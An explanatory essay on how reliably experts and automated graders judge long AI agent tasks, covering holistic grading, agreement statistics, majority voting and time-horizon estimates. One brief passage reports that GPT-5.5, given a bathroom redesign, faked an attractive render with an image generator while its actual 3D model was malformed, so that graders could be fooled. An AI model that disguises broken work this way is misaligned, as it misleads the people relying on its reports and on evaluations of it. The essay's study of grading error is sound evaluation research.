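# How reliable is expert grading of long AI agent tasks?

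## What holistic grading is and why agent evaluations use it

Holistic grading means giving a piece of work one overall grade instead of adding up separate marks. University teachers have long graded essays this way. Some evaluations of AI agents (AI systems that work through a task on their own, using software tools) now use holistic grading for tasks that would take a professional hours or weeks.

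In one project from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a client owns an engagement ring with an emerald-cut stone and wants to see it with a marquise cut, as a 3D model and as photorealistic renders in rose and yellow gold. The grader opens the client's brief, a reference photo with a table of specifications, and two sets of models and renders, one made by a paid professional and the other by an AI agent. The grader then decides whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The benchmark is built around this question and has 240 projects, most of them from freelance platforms. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026) shows the ring made by Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. It looks far better than earlier AI attempts, but a close look shows that the prongs are crudely rounded,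 and the Center thinks a client would not accept it as finished work.

An accept-or-reject verdict like this is an acceptability judgment, the simplest kind of holistic grade. The files the agent hands in are its deliverable. The professional's version is the reference deliverable, which shows the grader what level of work satisfied the original client.

Researchers call jobs like the ring long-horizon agentic tasks. An AI system carries them out over many steps with tools, and a skilled person would need hours or longer to do them. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, reports an average of 7 hours of expert work per task, with some tasks taking several weeks. For *DeliverBench*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 11 whole projects that had taken professionals weeks to months, and had agents do each one from the brief to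 the final package.

### Three ways to score one piece of work

An automatic test is a program that checks the deliverable and returns pass or fail. A rubric is a written list of criteria that the grader scores one by one, with a stated rule for combining the scores. A holistic grade uses no such list. In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Sadler (2009) describes a grader who attends to whatever stands out in the work, gradually forms a view of the whole, and places that view on the grading scale. The grader then uses criteria to explain the judgment already made.

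One small code change illustrates all three methods. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet a task from an open-source JavaScript library, which was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting emoji and other multi-part characters. According to METR's *Research Update* (2025), the function passed all 26 of the library developers' own tests, which the agent had never seen. On a checklist of five possible failures, METR's reviewer found that the core function worked, but that the change had too few tests, inadequate documentation, formatting problems and needlessly long code. A rubric with equal weights would give it one mark out of five. The overall verdict was that the project could not merge the change as it stood, although the reviewer estimated that the fixes would take 15 minutes.

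The same files can therefore get full marks, one mark out of five, or a rejection, depending on how they are graded. METR rejected the change because its rule treated any checklist failure as making a change unmergeable. A maintainer (a developer who decides what enters the project) grading holistically in Sadler's sense could weigh the four failures against the working function. One maintainer might accept the work because it needs only 15 minutes of tidying, while another might still reject it.

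### Why evaluators ask for an overall verdict

Automatic tests are fast, cheap and repeatable. But they can be brittle, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, and fail valid work that does not match the pattern the test's author expected. They also miss problems that nobody can write a test for. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) gives the example of a web interface whose code compiles but breaks the design system it was supposed to follow.

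An expert could put the design system into a rubric. Mazeika and colleagues tried using a rubric for each project but gave this up because a deliverable could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design and other work whose requirements are hard to write down. They instead adopted the approach reviewers use for scientific papers and grant proposals, which is to consider the whole submission and then give an opinion of it. This also saved time, since a trained grader can go straight to the major faults and stop at the first one that makes the work unusable.

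Their finding comes from preliminary trials, but the argument behind it is older. Sadler argues that even graders who never made a mistake would give many works different grades under the two methods, because a list fixed in advance often leaves out what is special about a particular work. He makes an exception for work where the criteria cover everything that matters to quality, such as a procedure that only has to be correct, efficient and robust. The string function is fairly close to this kind of work and the ring is far from it, which suggests that the case for holistic grading is much stronger for some agent tasks than for others.

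Another drawback of rubric totals is that they give partial credit. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models tasks from the regular work of Epoch AI, a research group, and the leading models scored 65 percent on average against a rubric. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer models the following month, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. Work that earns two-thirds of the marks may or may not be worth having, depending on which third is missing, and readers can't tell which third that is from the total.

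Other evaluators draw the opposite conclusion. *AsymmetryZero* (2026), a framework for turning expert preferences into explicit criteria, argues that an open-ended question leaves the grader to guess the grading policy, and that stating the criteria reduces variation. Gupta and Chandwani also favor rubrics. They found that AI graders agreed with each other more when experts had written the rubric than when a language model had. But their experiment compared a better rubric with a worse one and did not test either against an overall verdict.

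Liu and colleagues accept that scoring each file separately does not show whether the files fit together, but they address this by adding criteria for consistency between files and for whether the recipient could take over the whole package. If criteria like these capture what a client cares about, the problem with per-project rubrics may have been that they covered only the individual files.

The two methods may also differ less in practice than in principle. In *Mark my words*, Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011) asked 12 lecturers at two English universities to think aloud as they graded two written assignments each. The lecturers judged holistically. Many did not use the written criteria, and those who did mostly used them to check or justify a grade they had already reached. A study of 12 volunteers grading student essays is weak evidence about how engineers grade 3D models, but it suggests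 that a completed rubric can record a grade that was reached holistically.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently the same work gets the same grade, whether from different graders or from one grader at different times. Validity is how well a grade reflects the quality the evaluator wants to measure. A grading method can do well on one and badly on the other.

Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy that led to a better solution for the customer. The test counted this as a failure and would do so on every run. Human graders can be wrong just as consistently. The Center for AI Safety points out that when GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, was given a bathroom redesign, it used an image generator to fake an attractive render. The actual 3D model was malformed and had no textures. Ten graders who looked only at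 the render could all agree to accept the work.

Now suppose that ten jewelers each study the ring's geometry, finish and fit to the brief, and split six to four on whether to accept it. They are judging the right thing, and with enough jewelers the share who accept would closely follow the ring's quality, but any one jeweler's verdict is a poor guide to that quality. The procedure is valid on average, though as Sadler notes, unreliability weakens any inference from a single grade.

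### Where disagreement between graders comes from

The usual vocabulary for inconsistent judgments comes from *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, which defines noise as unwanted variation in judgments of the same case. In one study it cites, the average criminal sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by an average of three and a half years. The book divides noise into three types, all of which have counterparts in grading.

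Level noise corresponds to severity, a grader's general tendency to grade low or high: given the same 50 deliverables, one grader accepts 20 and another accepts 10. Pattern noise arises because people notice different things in the same work. A jeweler rejects the ring over its prongs and passes the bathroom, while an architect does the reverse, and the two may still have the same overall acceptance rate. Occasion noise is variation within one person, such as a grader who accepts the ring on Monday morning but would have rejected it late on Friday. Sibony and Sunstein consider pattern noise the largest of the three in many settings. It is also hard to remove, because an evaluator can adjust for a grader known to be strict, but no single adjustment would make the jeweler and the architect agree.

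Disagreement can also come from an unclear standard. If one grader takes "would accept" to mean without changes and another takes it to mean after a round of corrections, they will disagree about METR's 15-minute repair even if they agree on every fact about the code. Anthropic advises writing tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, because ambiguous tasks make scores noisier. Mazeika and colleagues try to clarify the standard by telling graders to judge as a reasonable client would, and to forgive the agent any minor flaw that the professional's version shares. Graders may not follow such instructions, however. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) wrote that they did not know what evaluators do to make experts think like a paying customer rather than react to superficial features.

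Bias here means an error that graders share. Sibony and Sunstein compare a team of shooters whose shots scatter all around the bullseye, which is noise, with a team whose shots cluster below and to the left of it, which is bias. Graders who all trust a good-looking render share a bias. Having several people grade the same work exposes noise, because their grades disagree, but it can't expose a bias they all have. Adding more graders of the same kind only makes the wrong answer look more reliable. To find a shared bias, an evaluator needs work whose quality is known from some other source.

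### Why long tasks may be harder to grade

There are reasons to expect all of these problems to grow with the length of the task, though for now they are hypotheses.

The most obvious difficulty is the number of files. A single GDPval task can come with 38 reference files, and the 11 projects in DeliverBench require 111 final deliverables, or about ten each. The files also have to agree with one another, and ten files make 45 pairs. A grader who reads them one at a time would miss inconsistencies between them. Liu and colleagues describe a financing project in which a client corrects a payment amount. The correction has to reach the schedule that later calculations use, but a grader who finds it in the change note may not check the schedule. The faked bathroom render was a different kind of hidden fault, visible only to someone who opened the 3D project.

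Long tasks also leave more choices to whoever does them, so two good deliverables may look very different. Even short tasks leave some choices open. In another of METR's examples, the agent's function returned the array it had worked through, while the human developer's version returned nothing, and the reviewer could not tell from the instructions which was right. Graders who have a reference deliverable may mark such differences as errors.

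Grading time also varies between evaluations. On the Remote Labor Index, graders spent an average of about 11 minutes judging projects that had taken professionals an average of 29 hours, or about 0.6 percent of the working time. Patwardhan and colleagues report more than an hour per comparison for their 7-hour tasks, a much larger share.

A short look may be enough, however, when the work is bad. If a grader has a 30 percent chance of noticing any given serious fault, and the chances are independent, the grader will catch at least one of five such faults about 83 percent of the time, and one is enough for a rejection. Length can therefore make poor work easier to reject. Mazeika and colleagues observed that AI deliverables in 2025 often had glaring errors, and they expect graders to agree less as the work gets more complex, unless evaluators use more experienced graders and give them more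 time. Agents have since improved. The Center for AI Safety puts the best acceptance rate on the index at 15.8 percent, up from 2.5 percent at its release. If the prediction is right, the difficult cases to grade are long deliverables that are almost good enough, and graders should now be seeing more of them.

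## How grading error changes a benchmark score

How far a benchmark score is from the truth depends on how often graders reject good work, how often they accept bad work, and how much of the work is good. To judge how far to trust a set of grades, evaluators usually have two or more people grade the same deliverables and measure how often they agree. Agreement does not show how far off the score is, and graders who reject nearly everything will agree most of the time, whatever they base their verdicts on.

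### Measuring agreement between graders

Percent agreement is the share of deliverables on which two graders give the same verdict. If two graders judge the same 100 deliverables and each accepts a different three, they agree on the 94 that both reject. Their agreement is 94 percent, even though no deliverable satisfies both graders.

Now suppose the two graders had each accepted 3 percent of the deliverables at random, without opening the files. Both would reject a given deliverable with probability 0.97 × 0.97, or 94.09 percent, and both would accept it with probability 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09 percent. They would agree 94.18 percent of the time, slightly more than the graders actually did.

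Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how far agreement exceeds this chance level:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. The two graders above have a kappa of (0.94 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418), or about −0.03. The table compares them with two other invented pairs, each of which also disagrees on six deliverables in 100, three in each direction.

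| Both accept | Both reject | Only one accepts | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 47 | 6 | 94% | 50.0% | 0.88 |
| 1 | 93 | 6 | 94% | 92.3% | 0.22 |
| 0 | 94 | 6 | 94% | 94.2% | −0.03 |

The pair who accept half of the work clearly share a standard. The other two pairs differ by a single deliverable that both graders accepted, which raises kappa from −0.03 to 0.22. When graders accept very little, kappa depends on a handful of deliverables, and an evaluator needs far more than 100 to estimate it well.

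Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The evaluator calculates chance disagreement by pooling all the grades regardless of who gave them, so alpha is lower when some graders are harsher than others. Alpha also works with more than two graders, with missing grades, and on scales with several points, where it can treat a four-point gap as worse than a one-point gap.

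For numerical grades, researchers often report the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in grades that comes from real differences between the works. If differences between works contribute 60 units of variance, differences in graders' severity contribute 15 and everything else contributes 25, the ICC for a single grader is 60/100, or 0.60. Averaging four graders per work cuts the 15 and 25 to a quarter, a total of 10, so the ICC of the average rises to 60/70, or 0.86. Some versions of the ICC leave out severity, so a reader needs to know which version a study used.

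A strict and a lenient grader who rank the works identically can have a correlation of 1 without ever giving the same grade. An ordinary correlation therefore doesn't measure agreement, although researchers sometimes report it as if it did. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, found this problem in their own benchmark, for which three people rated how well short strings of emojis captured the emotion of a sentence. The three raters' averages on a five-point scale were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. The pairwise correlations between their ratings were about 0.17, which the researchers had first described as low but positive agreement. Alpha was 0.014, close to what random ratings would produce.

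### From grading errors to a score

To see what grading does to the score, let p be the share of an agent's deliverables that are truly acceptable. For holistic grading, "truly" could mean the majority verdict of a very large panel of qualified graders with plenty of time. Let r be the false rejection rate, the share of acceptable deliverables that graders reject, and f the false acceptance rate, the share of unacceptable deliverables that they accept. Accepted work then comes from two places. Graders correctly accept a share 1 − r of the acceptable work, and they wrongly accept a share f of the rest:

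observed rate = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f

Suppose that 5 percent of deliverables are acceptable (p), and that graders reject 10 percent of the acceptable ones (r) and accept 3 percent of the unacceptable ones (f). Out of 1,000 deliverables, the graders accept 45 of the 50 acceptable ones and, on average, 28.5 of the 950 unacceptable ones. The observed rate is 7.35 percent, almost 1.5 times the true rate, and nearly four in ten acceptances are mistakes. If p is 50 percent, the same graders accept 450 acceptable deliverables and 15 unacceptable ones, so the observed rate is 46.5 percent, which is below the true rate.

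Random grading errors don't average out over many tasks, because the two kinds of mistake apply to different numbers of deliverables. At a true rate of 5 percent, there are 19 unacceptable deliverables for every acceptable one, so false acceptances outnumber false rejections even though each unacceptable deliverable has only a small chance of being accepted. Even when the two error rates, r and f, are equal at 10 percent, a true rate of 5 percent becomes an observed rate of 14 percent.

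The observed rate is too high when p is below f/(r + f) and too low when p is above it. In the example, the crossover is at 3/13, or about 23 percent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works through the relationship between true and observed rates for automated graders (AI models that do the grader's job). It builds on a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. The paper illustrates the problem with a grader that wrongly rejects 10 percent of correct work and wrongly accepts 30 percent of incorrect work, which makes the score too high for any agent whose true rate is below 75 percent.

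On a benchmark that agents mostly fail, false acceptances change the score far more than false rejections do. At a true acceptance rate of 5 percent, one extra percentage point of false acceptance adds 0.95 points to the score, while one extra point of false rejection removes only 0.05. A very low score also limits how high the false acceptance rate can be, because if graders accept good work more often than bad work, the observed acceptance rate can't be lower than the false acceptance rate on average. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index at its release had an acceptance rate of 2.5 percent, so, sampling error aside, graders can't have wrongly accepted much more than 2.5 percent of that agent's bad work. For an agent that scores 15.8 percent, the same reasoning allows a false acceptance rate of up to about 15.8 percent.

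Adding tasks does not remove this bias. With 240 tasks, an observed rate of 7.35 percent has a standard error of about 1.7 points from the random selection of tasks. With 2,400 tasks, the standard error falls to about 0.5 points, and the usual 95 percent interval runs from 6.3 to 8.4 percent, which excludes the true rate of 5 percent.

### Differences between agents

Rearranging the formula makes the effect on comparisons easier to see:

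observed rate = f + p(1 − r − f)

If r and f are the same for two agents, subtracting one observed rate from the other cancels the f at the front and leaves the true difference multiplied by 1 − r − f. In the example that factor is 0.87, so a true gap of 45 points between agents at 5 and 50 percent appears as 39.15 points. Grading error distorts ratios more when the true rates are low. An agent that improves from 5 to 10 percent has doubled its true rate, but its score goes from 7.35 to 11.7 percent, an increase of 59 percent.

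This shrinking doesn't change the order of the agents, but the order may change if graders' error rates differ between agents. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions from a multiple-choice benchmark with a known answer key. By that key, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two automated graders scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower than Qwen. Both graders were poor at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The factor 1 − r − f for Gemma was 0.09 with one grader and 0.18 with the other, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen.

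Expert graders could make the same kind of mistake if one agent's bad work looks better than another's. Suppose one agent succeeds on 10 percent of tasks and its failures are obvious, so graders accept only 2 percent of them. A second agent succeeds on 8 percent of tasks, but its failures come with polished renders, and graders accept 8 percent of them. If graders also wrongly reject 10 percent of each agent's successes, the better agent scores 10.8 percent and the worse one 14.6 percent.

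An evaluator who knows both error rates can undo the distortion by solving the formula for p:

p = (observed rate − f) / (1 − r − f)

For the 5 percent agent this gives (7.35 − 3) / 0.87, or 5 percent. The correction depends on accurate estimates of r and f. If the evaluator believes that f is 1 percent when it is really 3 percent, the corrected rate is 7.1 percent, which removes hardly any of the bias. Dividing by 1 − r − f also magnifies the sampling error, especially when the graders are poor. Using one set of error rates for two agents can also make the comparison less accurate. In Fiedler's biology comparison, this moved the estimated difference for one of the graders from −12.7 to −33 points, further from the truth than the uncorrected score.

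If graders make mistakes independently, how often they agree also depends on the two error rates and the share of work that is acceptable. Two graders with r at 10 percent and f at 3 percent agree on about 88 percent of deliverables when half of the work is acceptable, and their kappa is 0.76. When only 5 percent is acceptable, they agree on about 94 percent, but their kappa falls to 0.53, even though their error rates haven't changed. An agreement figure from one benchmark therefore may not hold for another with a different acceptance rate, or for the same benchmark after agents improve.

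### What a majority vote can fix

The obvious remedy is to have several people grade each deliverable and go with the majority. With three graders who err independently, a good deliverable fails only if at least two of them wrongly reject it. The probability of that is 3r²(1 − r) + r³, which is 2.8 percent when r is 10 percent. The same calculation turns a false acceptance rate of 3 percent into about 0.26 percent. The expected score for the 5 percent agent becomes

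0.05 × 0.972 + 0.95 × 0.0026 = 0.051

or about 5.1 percent, compared with 7.35 percent for a single grader. For the 50 percent agent the score rises from 46.5 to 48.7 percent. Tripling the amount of grading has removed most of the bias in both cases.

This improvement depends heavily on graders making their errors independently. Suppose instead that all the false acceptances come from 3 percent of the unacceptable deliverables, each with a convincing render and a broken model underneath, and that every grader accepts all of them. The vote still reduces false rejections, but f stays at 3 percent. The score is now 7.7 percent, further from the truth than with one grader, because fewer false rejections remain to offset the false acceptances. If half of the false acceptances are shared and half are independent, the vote gives about 6.3 percent, and adding more graders would never bring the score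 down to 5 percent.

Voting helps less the more often graders are wrong about the same works. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine AI models from seven model families. The models judged whether one short text followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of texts. Kohli treated the majority of 100 human labels as the right answer for each pair. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The models' majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 percent of the time. A majority vote of equally accurate graders with independent errors would have been right about 94 percent of the time.

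A formula from survey statistics expresses the overlap as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

Here k is the number of graders and c is the average correlation between their errors. Nine graders with a correlation of 0.391 give 2.18 effective votes. Adding more graders at the same correlation cannot raise that number above 1/c, which is about 2.6 here. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower average correlation, 0.206, for another panel of ten automated graders. At that correlation, the ten are equivalent to about 3.5 independent graders.

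Human graders may do better. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on three sets of short texts, although the method assumes that the people were interchangeable. Engineers who all inspect a design in the same 11 minutes, starting with the render, might share more of their mistakes than people labeling sentences do, or fewer if one engineer usually checks dimensions and another usually checks materials.

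### Separating agents, tasks and graders

Error rates describe graders as a group and leave out the differences between them. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for psychological and educational tests, handles those differences by splitting the variation in grades into parts. In essay scoring the thing being measured is the student. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), for example, an essay-scoring study of 30 writers, treats its tasks and graders as samples from larger pools that could have supplied others. For an agent benchmark, the thing being measured is the agent, and each grade is a sum:

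grade = overall average + agent + task + grader + (agent × task) + (agent × grader) + (task × grader) + remainder

The agent term is what the benchmark is meant to measure. The task term is the task's difficulty, and the grader term is the grader's severity. The terms in brackets are interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. An agent may be unusually good at bathroom tasks, a grader may be unusually hard on one agent's wordy code, and a jeweler may grade rings more strictly than floor plans. The remainder covers everything else, including the grader's mood that day.

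If every grader grades every agent on every task, averaging affects each part differently.

| Source of variation | What its variance is divided by | Does it affect the gap between two agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | Number of tasks | No |
| Grader severity | Number of graders | No |
| Task × grader | Tasks × graders | No |
| Agent × task | Number of tasks | Yes |
| Agent × grader | Number of graders | Yes |
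| Remainder | Tasks × graders | Yes |

Adding tasks therefore doesn't reduce the error from graders' severity or from their reactions to a particular agent. Suppose severity has a standard deviation of 10 points, so graders given the same large set of deliverables would typically have acceptance rates about 10 points above or below the average. If an evaluator splits the tasks among four randomly chosen graders, their average severity has a standard error of 10/√4, or 5 points. For an agent with an acceptance rate near 50 percent, using 240 tasks adds about 3.2 points of task sampling error, which brings the total standard error to about 6 points. With 2,400 tasks, the sampling error falls to 1 point, but the total is still 5.1. Having all four graders grade every task would not reduce the severity error either, because there would still be only four of them. Reducing that error to 2 points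 would take 25 graders.

The usual standard error treats each verdict as separate evidence, so it misses this entirely. With 2,400 verdicts, it would be 1 point, about a fifth of the real uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that in two applications with automated graders, standard errors that ignored the choice of grader and the wording of the prompt were 53 to 70 percent too small. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, the usual 95 percent intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew.

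Whether graders' severity counts as error depends on whose judgment the score is meant to represent. If a company wants to know whether its own four reviewers would accept an agent's work, their severity is part of the answer. Published benchmarks are normally used to make claims about clients or employers in general. For that purpose, the four reviewers are a sample, and their severity is a source of error because another four might have been stricter.

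### When severity cancels

Grader severity matters less when comparing two agents. If the same four people grade both agents on the same tasks, a strict grader lowers both scores and the order stays the same. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) states that, for agent leaderboards in general, such an effect cancels out only if the systems are evaluated under the same conditions and those conditions carry the same weight for each system.

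Long-running benchmarks can easily break this condition, because an evaluator may use different graders for an agent graded in January and another graded in June. If each panel has four graders and severity has a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 7 points from severity alone. The same problem arises within one round of grading if a strict grader happens to receive most of one agent's deliverables. Severity also doesn't cancel when evaluators compare a score with a fixed threshold, such as a 50 percent acceptance rate, because the threshold doesn't change with the graders' severity.

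When graders can only accept or reject work, differences in their leniency don't fully cancel out of a comparison between agents, even under good conditions. A lenient grader might accept 4 percent of one agent's work and 8 percent of another's, while a strict grader accepts 2 and 4 percent. Both rank the agents in the same order, but the gap is 4 points under the lenient grader and 2 under the strict one. The interaction between agent and grader never cancels. If one grader rewards careful documentation and another rewards visual polish, replacing one with the other can change which agent wins.

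Hardy and colleagues estimated how much adding tasks would improve the reliability of model rankings on 22 agent benchmarks. They studied the effect of scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools, rather than graders, but the algebra is the same. Even unlimited similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one web-navigation benchmark, reliability would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153, because models did well or badly depending on the scaffold and more tasks could not change that.

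### Two studies of tasks and graders

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied the same reasoning directly to graders, using 350,000 judgments in which AI models scored other models' answers. Reliability here means the variance between agents divided by that variance plus the error that affects their ranking. With a single grader and an unlimited number of tasks, every source of error disappears except the interaction between agent and grader, which leaves

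maximum reliability = agent variance / (agent variance + agent × grader variance)

Anand notes that this follows from standard theory. The paper's contribution is to measure how low the maximum reliability is. MT-Bench is a set of chat questions on which an AI model grades each answer from 1 to 10. With its own grading instructions, two graders and 30 questions gave a reliability of 0.75, the same as one grader and 77 questions. One grader could not reach 0.80, a common target, with any number of questions, because the maximum was 0.798. The formula puts the maximum for two graders at about 0.89.

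These figures depend on which graders are in the pool and what the evaluator asks them to do. In separate gradings that used a generic five-point scale for every benchmark, MT-Bench needed 25 graders to reach 0.80 when the pool included an old model and a deliberately weak one, but five when it contained only current models. On two other established benchmarks, the maximum for a single current model was above 0.80. When Anand asked which of two answers was better instead of asking for a score, the maximum rose to 0.986, but answers won 8.6 percentage points more often when they came first than second. Better questions helped more than additional graders, though the pairwise test was small, with only 11 agents in the final analysis.

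When the interaction between agent and grader is large, the ranking can depend on who does the grading, as it did in Sadab and Sakhawat's emoji benchmark. Three annotators, all fluent speakers of Bangla, each rated the output of eight AI models for the same 290 sentences, which makes 6,960 ratings with none missing. Gemma-3-27B came first. Removing one annotator would have put Claude-3-Haiku first, removing another would have put Mistral-Large first, and removing the third would have left Gemma in the lead. Claude-3-Haiku ranged from first place to last depending on who was on the panel.

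A conventional test on the averaged ratings found 19 of the 28 differences between pairs of models statistically significant. That test assumes that only these three annotators' opinions matter. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the three as a sample of possible annotators, none of the differences was significant. They calculate that the study had a reliability of 0.34, that 27 annotators would have raised it to 0.80, and that with three annotators no number of sentences would have been enough to reach 0.80. Models that produced more emojis got higher ratings overall, but one annotator strongly preferred longer strings and another showed no such preference, which explains part of the interaction between annotators and models.

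Neither study examined experts grading long agent tasks. Anand's graders were AI models reading single answers, and the annotators in the other study were judging between one and five emojis, a highly subjective task. The researchers also acknowledge that estimates from three people are imprecise. The algebra applies to expert grading too, but the size of each component does not carry over. An architect checking a floor plan against a brief, for example, has far more objective faults to find. An evaluator could estimate the components with a pilot in which several experts each grade the same deliverables from several agents.

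### What grading error does to a time horizon

Grading error has a larger effect when evaluators turn a score into some other quantity. METR's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes successfully half of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, fits a curve that can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

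where t is the time that a task takes a skilled person, h is the agent's time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 50 percent. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a program scores all 228 tasks in METR's suite. The following example is therefore hypothetical, and applies to an evaluator who wants to measure time horizons on work that only an expert can judge.

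Suppose that experts never accept bad work but reject 30 percent of good work. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found a similar rejection rate, with maintainers rejecting 32 percent of a set of human-written code changes that their projects had already merged. The observed success rate is then 0.7 times the true rate, so an observed 50 percent means a true rate of 0.5/0.7, or about 71 percent. The evaluator's estimate of the 50 percent time horizon is therefore a task length at which the agent actually succeeds about 71 percent of the time.

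The error in hours depends on b. If b is 1, the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, and tasks with a 50 percent success rate are 2.5 times as long as tasks with a 71 percent success rate. An agent with a true horizon of 10 hours therefore appears to have a horizon of 4 hours. If b is 0.5, success falls more slowly with length, the factor is 6.25, and the same agent appears to have a horizon of 1.6 hours. METR also estimates an 80 percent time horizon, which would be impossible to observe because graders would accept only 70 percent of the work even from an agent that never fails. These figures apply if the evaluator reads the horizon directly from the observed rates. Fitting METR's curve would give somewhat different numbers, since that curve approaches 100 percent success on very short tasks.

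Grading error may affect the growth trend less than the individual horizons. If b and the error rates are the same for all agents and task lengths, every horizon is too short by the same factor, and the measured doubling time is still correct. If graders reject more good work as tasks get longer, the best agents' horizons are shortened the most, and progress looks slower than it is. If graders instead accept more bad work because the deliverables are long, progress looks faster than it is.

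## Repeated expert grading of agent work

To apply these formulas, an evaluator needs several people's grades of the same deliverables. Few teams have collected such grades for agent work, and they report raw agreement of about 50 to about 94 percent. Much of that spread comes from differences in the quality of the deliverables and in how each team calculated agreement, so higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean more reliable graders.

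### The Remote Labor Index

A grader on the Remote Labor Index works in a web-based viewer that can display dozens of file types, from spreadsheets to 3D models. They give the agent's version one of three grades and write a justification. A 1 means that a reasonable client would not accept the work. A 2 means that the client would accept it and that it meets the brief as well as the professional's version does. A 3 means that it is also better overall than the professional's version.

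The graders were trained workers and subject experts. Mazeika and colleagues asked them to spend at most 20 minutes on each deliverable, and the graders took 11.4 minutes on average. Three independent graders decide each project by majority vote. However, the paper's appendix mentions two or three gradings per project, so the third grader may sometimes have only broken ties.

The paper reports 94.4 percent agreement on accepting or rejecting work but does not give the formula. The figure could be the share of grader pairs who gave the same verdict, the share of projects on which all three graders agreed, or the share of individual votes that matched the majority. When one of three graders dissents, for example, only one of the three pairs agrees, but two of the three votes match the majority. The table shows what each reading would imply if three graders voted on every project.

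| Meaning of 94.4% | Projects with a split vote | Kappa if 3% of votes accept | Kappa if 5% of votes accept | Kappa implied by the published scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs giving the same verdict | 8.4% | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.14 to 0.36 |
| Projects with a unanimous verdict | 5.6% | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.22 to 0.46 |
| Votes matching the majority | 16.8% | not possible | not possible | 0.03 to 0.18 |

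On the pairwise reading, agreement of 94.4 percent is barely above the 94.2 percent expected by chance if graders accept 3 percent of the work. If they accept 5 percent, chance agreement falls to 90.5 percent and kappa rises to about 0.41. The third reading is impossible at either acceptance rate. It implies that 16.8 percent of projects had split votes, and since each of those projects received at least one acceptance, at least 5.6 percent of all votes would have to be acceptances.

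The last column uses the six agents' average score in the original paper, 1.75 percent. A score is the share of projects with at least two accepting votes. Kappa is at the top of each range if all of those projects won three votes and at the bottom if they all won two. The calculation assumes that the agreement figure and the scores come from the same gradings. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's leaderboard, describes the 94.4 percent as "achieved using a majority vote from three independent evaluators". This fits the third reading but may only describe how the graders reach a verdict. Across all three readings, kappa could be from 0.03 to 0.46, so the published figure doesn't establish how reliable the graders are.

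Mazeika and colleagues revised the grading instructions and checked the graders' work until agreement on a random subset of projects reached at least 85 percent. Graders using the final instructions agreed 94.4 percent of the time. The target was easy to meet because so little of the work was acceptable.

The team also audited every acceptance to remove false ones, so the final scores don't depend on the graders' votes alone. To look for false rejections, two of the paper's authors regraded one agent deliverable from each of 50 random projects and found no acceptable work that graders had rejected. From this they conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the false negative rate is at most 5.8 percent.

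That limit applies to wrong rejections as a share of all sampled deliverables. The false rejection rate *r* in the earlier formulas is a share of acceptable deliverables only, so it could be far higher. For example, if an agent scores 2.5 percent and graders wrongly rejected another 5.8 percent of its deliverables, its true rate would be 8.3 percent, and the graders would have rejected about 70 percent of its acceptable work. Ruling this out would require a sample with many more acceptable deliverables.

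For a separate ranking, graders compared two agents' deliverables and judged which was closer to acceptance and which was better overall. Each comparison took 17.4 minutes on average. Graders could call a tie, and they agreed with each other 56.9 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. They picked opposite winners 5.9 percent of the time, so in most disagreements, one grader called a tie and the other picked a winner.

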